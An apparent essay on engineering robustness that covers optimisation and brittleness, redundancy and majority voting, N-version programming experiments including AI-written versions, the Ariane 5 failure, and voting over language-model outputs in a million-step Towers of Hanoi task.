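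Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, asked language models to pick out plausible deviations, then checked every combination of them. For the buffer, GPT-5.2 suggested 18 extra steps, and the controller could tolerate 15 of them together. It could not tolerate a part sticking in the buffer during unloading, because it would let in the next part as if the first had gone. They also analysed the alternating-bit protocol, which labels successive messages 0 and 1 so that a receiver can recognise repeats. Their model of normal conditions had a perfect channel, but the protocol also tolerated some forms of message loss, duplication and corruption.

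The guarantee now covers only the deviations that the language model lists. For the alternating-bit protocol, GPT-5.2 listed 16 deviations, and the researchers judged 10 of them feasible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 168, of which 60 were feasible, and the two lists had only 5 in common. GPT-5.2 therefore missed at least 55 feasible deviations. The checking program had not finished with Claude's longer list after 24 hours. Newer models may miss fewer deviations, and a better algorithm would help with long lists, but neither can guarantee that a list is complete.

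For deviations that are not on the list, Kang suggests a monitor that watches the environment while the system runs. If the monitor recognises a listed deviation, it starts the prepared remedy. If it detects an unlisted one, it takes a more drastic step, such as an orderly shutdown. Shutting down suits a server or a delivery robot but not Sussman's autopilot, for which it may be the worst choice. Premise 5 is most convincing for machines like the autopilot, which have no safe way to stop.

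### Proof or optimisation?

According to Meira-Góes and colleagues, the makers of the Therac-25 omitted the interlocks because they considered them expensive. That decision didn't involve a demand for proof. This suggests that brittleness may instead come from optimising a system for the disturbances its designers expect.

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle developed this idea under the name "highly optimised tolerance". The main example in their *Highly Optimized Tolerance* is an imaginary forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if there is a tree on it, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. In a randomly planted forest, the yield collapses once the trees are dense enough to form one huge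 connected cluster. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks, and the designed forests reached yields above 0.9.

The designed forest has two weaknesses that the random one lacks. One tree in the wrong place can carry fire across a firebreak. The forest is also very sensitive to where sparks fall, because the designer put most of the firebreaks where sparks were common and left large unbroken stands where they were rare. If sparks begin to land evenly, large fires become more frequent than small ones.

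A calculation with two halves of a forest shows the size of the effect. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the best layout and found that the ideal area of a patch of trees is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the chance of a spark there. If sparks are eight times rarer in the north than in the south, northern patches should be four times as large, say 4 hectares against 1. With the same total length of firebreak, a forester could instead make every patch 1.78 hectares. The average area that burns per fire is then:

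| Layout | Sparks mostly in the south, as expected | Sparks mostly in the north |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for southern sparks | 1.33 ha | 3.67 ha |
| Equal patches | 1.78 ha | 1.78 ha |

The optimised layout loses a quarter less than the equal patches when the forecast is right, and about twice as much when it is wrong. This model involves no proof, so brittleness can arise without one. A demand for proof could even make the forest less brittle. If a rule required the forester to prove that no single spark could burn more than 2 hectares, wherever it fell, the optimised layout would fail and the equal patches would pass. The proof would still assume that fire never jumps a firebreak.

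The forest also suggests that brittle design may cause the demand for proof as often as it results from it, so Sussman may have cause and effect partly reversed. In a statement reproduced in the blog post *The Feyerabend Project & Gerry Sussman* (2007), he complains that current systems are "unreasonably dependent on the correctness of the implementation". The optimised forest depends in the same way on every square of its firebreaks, and someone who has built such a system has good reason to verify every part of it.

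Carlson and Doyle stress that their model is not meant to be a realistic picture of any system, so it shows that optimisation can cause brittleness but not how often it does. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found a similar trade-off in networks with linear dynamics, which cannot be both maximally robust to changes in their connections and maximally efficient at tasks such as passing on information. The computer scientist David Ackley found a similar pattern in sorting programs, where a slow method coped better with faulty comparisons than a fast one.

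Some kinds of optimisation also have this effect less than others. Newman and colleagues changed the goal so that very large fires counted more heavily against a layout. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger penalty, while disastrous fires became much rarer. They conjecture that such forests would also suffer less from misplaced trees and changes in where sparks land.

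Premise 4 therefore holds for parts that designers have tuned closely to expected conditions, but premise 3 overstates how much proof contributes to brittleness. Sussman names both optimisation and proofs of correctness as practices that conflict with robust design, but the evidence against optimisation is stronger.

### Planning for failure and settling for "good enough"

Steven Gribble, who worked on a storage system spread over a cluster of computers, took a more moderate position than Sussman. According to Huang's summary of Gribble's 2001 workshop paper, most designers predict the operating conditions and then build a system that works well in them. Gribble calls this "precognition" and argues that systems that rely on it alone tend to be fragile. His criticism applies equally to designers who test their predictions and those who prove theorems from them.

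Small disturbances repeatedly brought down his cluster. When the cluster ran near full capacity, a slightly busier machine would fall behind in reclaiming memory, which slowed it further until it held up every machine that had to coordinate with it. In another case, all the machines had a slow memory leak. They had started together and carried equal loads, so they ran out of memory at nearly the same time. As the first ones failed, the system moved their work to the remaining machines, which then leaked faster. Alderson and Doyle (2010) observe that many past failures came from side effects of mechanisms that promised benefits, including robustness, which should worry Sussman as much as it worries the supporters of proof.

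Gribble's remedies are spare capacity, turning away excess work, monitoring that adjusts the system as it runs, and designs that expect parts to fail and recover quickly. None of them conflicts with proving some components correct. They still require prediction, because an engineer must estimate how much capacity is enough and at what load to start refusing work.

In *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (Shaw, 2024), Mary Shaw, who worked on program verification around 1980, asks how much assurance each system needs, an approach she calls "sufficient correctness". She starts from the fact that real software rarely has a complete specification, and nobody can verify a program against a specification that doesn't exist. People still rely on imperfect software every day. Windows 2000, for example, reportedly shipped with 63,000 known "defects". Shaw also argues that service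 can get worse by degrees, so a system isn't always either working or broken, and that how much worse is acceptable depends on the use.

Her test is how bad the consequences of a failure would be and how likely a person is to notice and correct it. By this test, the hospital robot's brakes warrant a proof, but the menu screen does not, because a patient who sees the wrong soup will complain. The matrix program is harder to place, because its mistakes may be harmless in a homework exercise but are difficult for users to notice. Shaw adds that the need for assurance may grow as software becomes more capable. Software that takes over more work also leaves fewer people in a position to notice when it goes wrong.

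## How does redundancy protect against faults nobody predicted?

Shaw's test is whether a person is likely to notice a failure and correct it. Nobody in a hospital corridor can check the robot's speed reading before it brakes. But engineers could fit three speed sensors instead of one, and have the program use the reading that at least two of them share. This is a form of *redundancy*, which means having more capacity, copies or checks than a task needs when nothing goes wrong.

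Suppose a robot with three speed sensors is moving at 2 m/s and one sensor reports 1 m/s. The other two outvote it, and the robot brakes in time. The vote depends only on the readings, so it works the same way whether the cause is a loose wire, spilled liquid or a fault no engineer has ever seen in a speed sensor. Johnson (2022), in *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, calls this fault masking and points out that the simplest voting systems hide a fault without detecting it.

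### Two out of three

Suppose each of three units gives a wrong answer with probability q, and a fault in one makes a fault in the others no more likely. The majority is wrong if exactly two units are wrong or if all three are. There are three ways to choose the two wrong units, each with probability q²(1 − q), and all three are wrong with probability q³. The majority therefore fails with probability

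3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

If q is 0.01, the vote fails with a probability of about 0.0003, or about 34 times less often than a single unit. If q is 0.5, the vote makes no difference. Above 0.5, voting makes failure more likely. For example, three units that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time.

Units that wear out can cross this line during use. Lyons and Vanderkulk studied computers for space and military missions, where repair was impractical, in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962). They assumed that parts fail permanently and at a constant rate. A single computer then has a 37% chance of surviving for its average lifetime. By their formula, three computers with majority voting have only a 31% chance of lasting that long, because two of the three must still be working. On average, the trio fails after five-sixths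 of a single computer's average lifetime. It is more reliable than a single computer only on missions shorter than about 0.7 of that lifetime.

They solved this by voting more often. They divided the computer into 60 small modules, tripled each one, and put voters between them. Each module is far more reliable than the whole computer, and the system can survive many failures as long as no two occur in the same trio. With perfect voters, the chance of surviving one lifetime rises to 95%.

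### Independence, a reliable voter and repair

The formula assumes that the units fail independently. Suppose q is still 0.01, but one fault in ten strikes all three units at once. The probability that the majority fails is then about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure, mostly because of the shared faults. Adding more copies would not help. Three copies of one program contain the same bugs, and experiments have found that even separately written programs share some faults. The mopped floor is also a shared cause, because even three perfect speed sensors do not improve the robot's grip.

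If a single voter fails, the whole system fails, so designers often triple the voters as well. But the system must eventually produce one result. Johnson notes that most aircraft have only one motor to move each control surface. One solution avoids voting by having three processors each send current through a coil of a shared transformer, and the combined current drives the motor. If one processor stops, the motor lags behind its target, and the other two respond by supplying more current. If one sticks at full power, another can cancel it out while the third controls the motor.

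The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how bad the voters can be. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), he gave each voter its own probability ε of producing the wrong output. If the incoming signals are wrong with probability η, the voter's output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Repeated voting keeps the error rate near 10% when ε is 0.08, but when ε is one-sixth or more, the output after enough steps is no better than a coin toss. Even with better voters, a machine that delivers its answer on one wire can't be more reliable than the last part before that wire.

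To get past this limit, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same signal. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra parts bring the wires back towards agreement, for example by taking random groups of three and passing on the majority value. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from parts that fail once in 200 operations, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable, but he called the technique impractical for the technology of his day. He also called his assumption that a part's chance of failing never changes unrealistic. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result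 because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

Repair matters because a masked fault is easy to overlook. Once one of three units has failed for good, the majority is wrong whenever either of the others fails. If q is 0.01, the probability of that is about 0.02, twice that of a single unit failing. Designers therefore add spares and have the system report disagreements. Johnson describes "hot" spares, which run alongside the working units and can take over at once, and "cold" spares, which stay switched off to save power, as on a satellite. Gács (1986) observes that a computer built from unreliable parts must also actively maintain its stored information, because the information decays wherever the computer keeps it.

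### Doing the work again

Using three sensors is redundancy in space, because the extra units work side by side. Redundancy in time means one unit does the same work several times. It needs no extra hardware and protects against temporary faults, such as electrical interference that spoils one reading. It does not help if a loose wire causes the same wrong reading every time. It also causes delay. If a reading takes 10 milliseconds, two extra readings use up 4 cm of the 16 cm the robot has to spare on a dry floor.

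Ackley (2013) showed in *Beyond efficiency* that an ordinary program can contain this kind of redundancy even if nobody planned it. He compared three ways of sorting a shuffled deck of 52 cards. Bubble sort goes through the deck repeatedly, swapping neighbouring cards that are out of order. Quick sort picks one card, puts the lower cards on one side of it and the higher cards on the other, then does the same within each part. Merge sort builds sorted groups and merges them into larger ones by repeatedly taking the lower of the two front cards. On long lists, quick sort and merge sort are much faster than bubble sort.

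Ackley then made the comparisons unreliable, so that 10% of them returned a random answer. He scored each result by adding up how far every card was from its proper place. A perfect deck scores 0, a reversed deck scores 1,352, and a randomly shuffled deck averages 901. Over 1,000 decks, bubble sort had by far the lowest average error. According to Ackley, this is because bubble sort repeats comparisons, so later ones repair many earlier mistakes, and moves a card only one place at a time, so each mistake does little damage. In quick sort, by contrast, a card that lands on the wrong side of the first split is never compared with the cards on the other side again.

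He also tested an obvious objection, that the fast methods could check their comparisons. When quick sort and merge sort made each comparison six times and used the most common answer, they became competitive with bubble sort. The original result looks less surprising given how many comparisons each method makes. On 52 cards, a textbook bubble sort makes 1,326 comparisons, while merge sort makes at most 249, or up to 1,494 with six repeats. With roughly equal numbers of comparisons, the two methods were about equally robust.

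Ackley called the repeats "a cheap hack" because they suited independent faults, while real faults often come in bursts. In another test, the comparator also repeated its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's average error rose to nearly 90, but quick sort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650. Even with six repeats, the errors of quick sort and merge sort stayed above 250. Six answers in a row from this comparator are far from independent. Bubble sort returns to a pair of cards only after many other comparisons, which probably explains part of its advantage.

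Ackley concludes that robustness requires redundancy and that efficiency removes it. He blames the habit of designing software for "Correctness and Efficiency Only", which assumes that the hardware never fails. The ordinary proofs that the three sorting methods are correct all assume reliable comparisons, so they give no reason to prefer bubble sort. To choose between the methods, an engineer would have to specify how much error is acceptable when comparisons fail. Ackley wants researchers to measure this kind of error in more programs.

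His thesis needs some qualification. Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) had run a similar test in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, where random noise mostly confused items of nearly equal value. In general, methods that made more comparisons were more accurate. But insertion sort, which places items one by one into a sorted list, was both slow and inaccurate, because one faulty comparison could upset the positions of many other items. Merge sort beat insertion sort, quick sort and two other methods when both accuracy and the number of comparisons were considered. The most robust method was a round robin, in which each item is compared once with every other and ranked by its number of wins. It also beat bubble sort on the same two measures. So extra work does not make a program robust unless the extra results can correct one another, as they do in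 a round robin, where one wrong result changes an item's total by only a single win.

The extra computation that robust methods need also depends heavily on the size of the task. Ackley's laptop sorted a billion items with quick sort in under ten minutes, whereas bubble sort would take years. He recommends robust methods mainly for small jobs on computers that would otherwise sit idle, and suggests programs that do more checking when they have time to spare. Checking still uses electricity, which matters for a battery-powered phone or robot.

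### Different ways to do the same job

Copies share their weaknesses, so Sussman puts more emphasis on *degeneracy*, a biologist's term for several different mechanisms that can each perform the same function. A second kidney is plain redundancy because it adds more of the same capacity. Human metabolism is degenerate because the body can get energy from carbohydrates, fats or proteins, each of which it digests differently. Similarly, someone who hurts a finger can still pick up a cup by using the other fingers in a different grip. The genetic code is also degenerate. It has 64 three-letter "words" for about 20 amino acids, so many mutations leave a protein unchanged.

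Different mechanisms can still depend on the same thing. If the hospital robot can brake with its motor as well as with brake pads, it can stop when the pads wear out. But both methods act through the tyres, so a wet floor weakens both.

Sussman proposes bringing degeneracy into software through goal-directed invocation, an old technique from artificial intelligence. The program specifies a goal instead of calling a particular procedure by name, and the programmer links several procedures to that goal. The system can try them one after another, run them in parallel and take the first to finish, or compare their answers. It can also record each case in which a procedure fails, so that programmers can improve that procedure.

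When a program can check whether an answer is acceptable, it doesn't need a majority. Sussman calls this "generate and test", and his model is the way a cell supports its shape. The cell grows stiff protein tubes in all directions, and only those that meet a stabiliser in the cell membrane last. The process that grows the tubes needs no information about the final shape. In a program, a reliable test means that one good answer out of three is enough, so the system fails only if all three procedures do, which has probability q³ if they fail independently:

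| Each procedure fails | Majority vote fails | Generate and test fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 65% | 22% |

A program that can test its results can be useful even if its procedures usually fail. However, many problems have no reliable test. Trying alternatives can also take too long, since 20 choices between two options give more than a million combinations. Sussman proposes labeling each piece of data with the choices that produced it, so that after a failure the program reconsiders only the choices that could have contributed.

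Programs that work differently can also check each other before they finish. Suppose one program computes a moving ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, and another computes the two energies added together. The two results should add up to the ball's momentum times its velocity. For a 2 kg ball moving at 3 m/s with 5 joules of potential energy, the results are 4 and 14 joules, and momentum times velocity is 18 joules. An error in just one result would show up immediately. But if both programs used the same wrong value for the potential energy, the errors would cancel and the check would pass.

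*Evolutionary Mechanics* (Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues, 2011) tested degeneracy in simulated fleets of military vehicles. Each vehicle could do two kinds of task and divide its time between them. In "redundant" fleets, any two vehicles shared both tasks or neither. "Degenerate" fleets could also include vehicles that shared just one. A computer search improved each fleet for a set of expected demands, and the researchers then changed the demands.

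A fleet of four vehicles shows why the overlap matters. Let each vehicle do one job a day, and call the kinds of task A, B, C and D:

| Jobs required | Jobs left undone by AB, AB, CD, CD | Jobs left undone by AB, BC, CD, DA |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0 | 0 |
| Two B, two C | 0 | 1 |
| Two A, one B, one C | 1 | 0 |
| Two A, two B | 2 | 1 |

There are 35 ways to divide four jobs among the four tasks. The redundant fleet can handle 9 of these combinations and the overlapping fleet 15, although both have four vehicles with two skills each.

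The simulations gave a similar result on a larger scale. Redundant fleets did slightly better than degenerate ones, and often performed perfectly, when demand shifted only within the pairs of tasks their vehicles covered. Their performance dropped sharply once changes went beyond their design limits. Degenerate fleets also got worse when demand shifted between arbitrary tasks, but they coped substantially better. They needed more rounds of adjustment to assign vehicles to tasks, although most of the benefit came in the early rounds.

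Whitacre and colleagues left out the cost of designing new kinds of vehicle and the savings from buying many identical ones, both of which would favour redundant fleets. Demand for each task changed unexpectedly, but no vehicle broke down and no new kind of task appeared. The results therefore support degeneracy as a protection against unexpected mixtures of familiar demands, but are weaker evidence that it protects against new kinds of demand.

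### When do two answers agree?

Voting also needs a rule for handling small differences between healthy sensors. Three working speed sensors might report 1.98, 2.00 and 2.03 m/s, and a voter that looks for two identical readings would treat the system as broken. Johnson describes two common solutions. The voter can ignore the last few digits, or it can select the middle value, which lies within the range of the good readings as long as only one sensor is wrong. These solutions suit control systems, where small differences rarely matter, but two computers that calculate a bank balance must agree exactly.

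Any such rule partly specifies what the system must do. Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, notes that a specification can be very partial and can accept any of a set of results, such as any response time under 200 milliseconds. Suppose three route planners send the hospital robot down three different corridors. An exact vote finds no majority, even if all three routes are fine. To make the vote work, an engineer has to define when two routes are equally acceptable, perhaps when both avoid the stairs and deliver the soup within five minutes. That definition is already a partial specification, and once the engineer formalizes it, someone can prove that the voter follows it.

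## Do independently built versions fail on the same inputs?

*N-version programming* extends voting from hardware faults to software bugs, which identical copies of a program would all share. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, the programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. Chen and Avižienis proposed the method in the late 1970s, and engineers soon used two-program forms of it in transport. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. On the railway around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

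The method works only if the teams make different mistakes. If two programs fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, they fail together on one input in a million. But if both teams misread the same sentence of the specification, both programs will be wrong whenever that sentence matters. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which several redundant parts fail on the same input or from the same cause.

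### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), ran the first large test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, which came from an aerospace company. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

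Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, ten times as many. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on each of two inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others made a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer covered only one of these cases. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and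 another to fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification. All the common faults they had analysed involved programs from both universities.

Voting still removed about 94% of the failures. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about one input in a million.

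### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual classroom process, with too little testing and none of the strict rules that N-version programming requires. They cited their own flight-control study at UCLA, in which six teams removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

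In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are a poor guide to how often programs fail together, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. A group that included one of the critics did test for independence, using 20 programs from a NASA experiment, and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in detail, so the six programs had almost the same design.

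The reply is convincing on independence, but the critics were right that the process matters. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that voting among three versions cut the average failure rate by a factor of only 4 in the NASA experiment, but by about 13 in a later flight-control experiment with much more testing and better handling of questions about the specification. Ambiguous specifications had caused many of the common faults in earlier experiments. In the later one, a coordinator sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. This process also left fewer faults in each program, which would have helped anyone using just one.

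Knight and Leveson worried mainly that people would rely on N-version programming for extremely high reliability. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how much estimates of that reliability depend on assuming that the versions fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If their failures are independent, the probability that the majority will be wrong at some point in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

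Testing can't practically establish that two programs almost never fail together, because it would take about as many tests as showing directly that the whole system almost never fails. If the target is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli calculate that a single test system would have to run for over a million years, on average, before it failed once. With 10,000 systems running at the same time, the average wait would still be 114 years.

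### Some inputs are harder than others

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained why keeping the teams apart is not enough. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programs that fail on it, counting every program that such teams might write. Now pick two programs at random. Each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

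Here E is the average over inputs, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Independence predicts only the first term, E[θ]². The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. When difficulty varies, even teams that never communicate will produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail at a rate of 0.005², or 0.000025. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, which is a hundred times higher.

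In this case a majority vote among three programs gives no benefit at all, because each program is wrong half the time on the hard inputs. Voting is more useful when each hard input defeats a smaller share of the programs. In every row of this table, the average program fails on 0.5% of inputs:

| Which inputs are hard | Two programs fail together | Vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.5% of programs | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
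| 5% of inputs defeat a tenth of programs | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% of inputs defeat half of programs | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% of inputs defeat all programs | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the second row, two programs fail together 20 times as often as independence predicts, yet voting still removes more than two-thirds of the failures. The benefit disappears only when half or more of the programs fail on the hard inputs. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no input caused more than 8 of the 27 programs to fail, which helps explain why voting worked so well there despite the shared mistakes.

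An input can be "hard" in this sense without being difficult for the programmer. Bishop describes an effect called error masking. Suppose the hospital robot must brake if it detects a wall, a person or a staircase. If there is a wall, a mistake in the staircase check changes nothing, because the robot brakes anyway. Suppose also that two programs each get the staircase check wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, and that the corridor is free of walls and people on 10% of inputs. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail together on 0.0001% of inputs. They fail together on 0.001%, ten times as often, because both programs' mistakes show up only when there are no walls or people. The interceptor specification combines many conditions in this way, and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case for the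 effect.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs that different methods produce. If teams using method A find input x hard to a degree θ_A(x), and teams using method B to a degree θ_B(x), then a program from each will fail together with probability

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose 1% of inputs cause half of A's programs to fail, and a different 1% cause half of B's to fail. A program from A and one from B will never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Bishop gives a real example from a nuclear reactor protection project. Two programs had faults in similar functions, but one's only errors were outputting 1 instead of 0, and the other's were outputting 0 instead of 1, so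 at least one was always right.

Under this theory, forcing the teams to work differently is better than just keeping them apart, but the theory does not identify which differences will help. According to Bishop, the choice of programming language had little effect on how many faults the programs shared in the early experiments. Large programs with long separate histories may share fewer faults. The blog post *Independence in N-Version Programming* describes a compiler tester who half-expected several compilers to share a bug, perhaps from a flawed description in a standard textbook, but had not found one. Comparing compilers would miss a bug they all shared, although a bug shared by only some of them should show up as a disagreement.

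### Versions written by AI

For decades the main practical obstacle to N-version programming was that N versions take roughly N times as much work as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much less expensive to write, and that people have begun to experiment with many implementations of one specification. Three studies from 2026 tested how well this works.

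*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. It used the same interceptor specification, with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 qualifying tests. When these programs were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess was larger within a single language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with about 3 expected.

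Most of the faulty programs shared a geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but often a smaller circle can contain them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) all fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly reject a circle of radius 6. The mistake is the same in Pascal, Python and Rust, so changing the language did not remove it.

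Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a three-way vote, but it would have fallen below one if the programs had failed independently. The average exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because one program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Voting helped most clearly in the worst case. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

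A wider study had less favourable results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 competition-style problems in five languages. After they removed programs that failed basic tests, an average of 88% of the remaining programs solved their problems completely. Three-way voting raised this to 90%, and five-way voting to 91%. The improvement from three-way voting was only 43% of what it would have been if the versions had failed independently, and only 27% when all three versions came from the same model.

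Varying the prompts had almost no effect, even when they asked for unconventional solutions. Using different models helped more, but weaker models can outvote a stronger one. The most reliable pair of models reached 97%, while the better of the two reached 98% alone. Even failures that looked unrelated often had a common cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, without examining how the values were arranged.

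Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied pairs in which one correct program is enough, so the pair fails only if both programs do. This suits a reactor protection system in which either program can order a shutdown, although it also means that either can cause a false alarm. The researchers compared AI-written programs with thousands that people had submitted to a programming website before language models were common. They measured how many times more reliable a pair was than an average single program:

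| Task and failure rate of single programs | Two human | Two AI | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human program with an AI program worked best in both cases, and for some groups of programs it did even better than if the programs had failed independently, as Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. The 3n+1 task suggests why. It uses sequences that start from a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until they reach 1. Given two numbers, a program must find the longest sequence that starts between them. People's programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, but programs from commercial AI models failed on these only about 2.5% of the time. The first number is larger than the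 second in exactly 3,725 cases. Probably many people assumed that the smaller number would come first, while most of the commercial models' programs allowed for either order.

These tasks are tiny, and solutions to them have been online for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Almeida and colleagues also discarded the least reliable programs step by step to reach such low failure rates, and they warn that a single remaining fault can dominate the most extreme figures. Results also differ on whether using different programming languages helps. Pairing AI-written programs in C++ and Java helped greatly on 3n+1, but in Ron and colleagues' experiment many programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The difference probably depends on the kind of mistake, since a new language may prevent an overflow or a mishandled input but does not correct a misunderstanding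 of circle geometry.

All three studies used models weaker than the best of late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and Nogueira and colleagues found that those mistakes overlapped less with those of other models. Programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

### Identical units and a crafted proof

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 in the way shown in the bottom row of the earlier table, where a hard input makes every program fail. It carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one in control and one on standby. Both failed when converting a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed to a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number small, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The standby unit shut down first, and the active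 unit followed within a tenth of a second. The flight computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

Each unit had followed its design, which was to shut down after any error of this kind. That makes sense when the cause is a broken part, because the other unit probably still works, but not when both units share a bug. A separately written program might have survived. However, the inquiry board found that the requirements for the guidance units did not include the new rocket's trajectory, so a second team could easily have relied on the same outdated assumption.

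Redundancy can also fail when the versions have different bugs. In July 2026, someone crafted a proof of a false statement to exploit one bug in Lean's kernel and another in Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, so the second checker gave no protection.

A proof that triggers both bugs is very unlikely to arise by accident. If one proof in a million triggered the first bug and, independently, one in a million triggered the second, only one in a trillion would trigger both. But these odds apply only if nobody is choosing the inputs, and an attacker who knows of both bugs needs only one proof that triggers them together. A second checker is still a good defence against ordinary errors, and it makes an attack harder because the attacker must find two flaws instead of one.

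### A million small votes

Voting can work very well when each decision is small. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure. The researchers used a separate call to the model for each move. Each call included the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the new position.

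For every move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p, and its errors are independent and all favour the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.999, the system's chance of making over a million moves without an error is practically zero with k = 1, where it accepts the first answer it gets. The chance rises to about 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. In the experiment, the system used k = 3 with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and made every move correctly.

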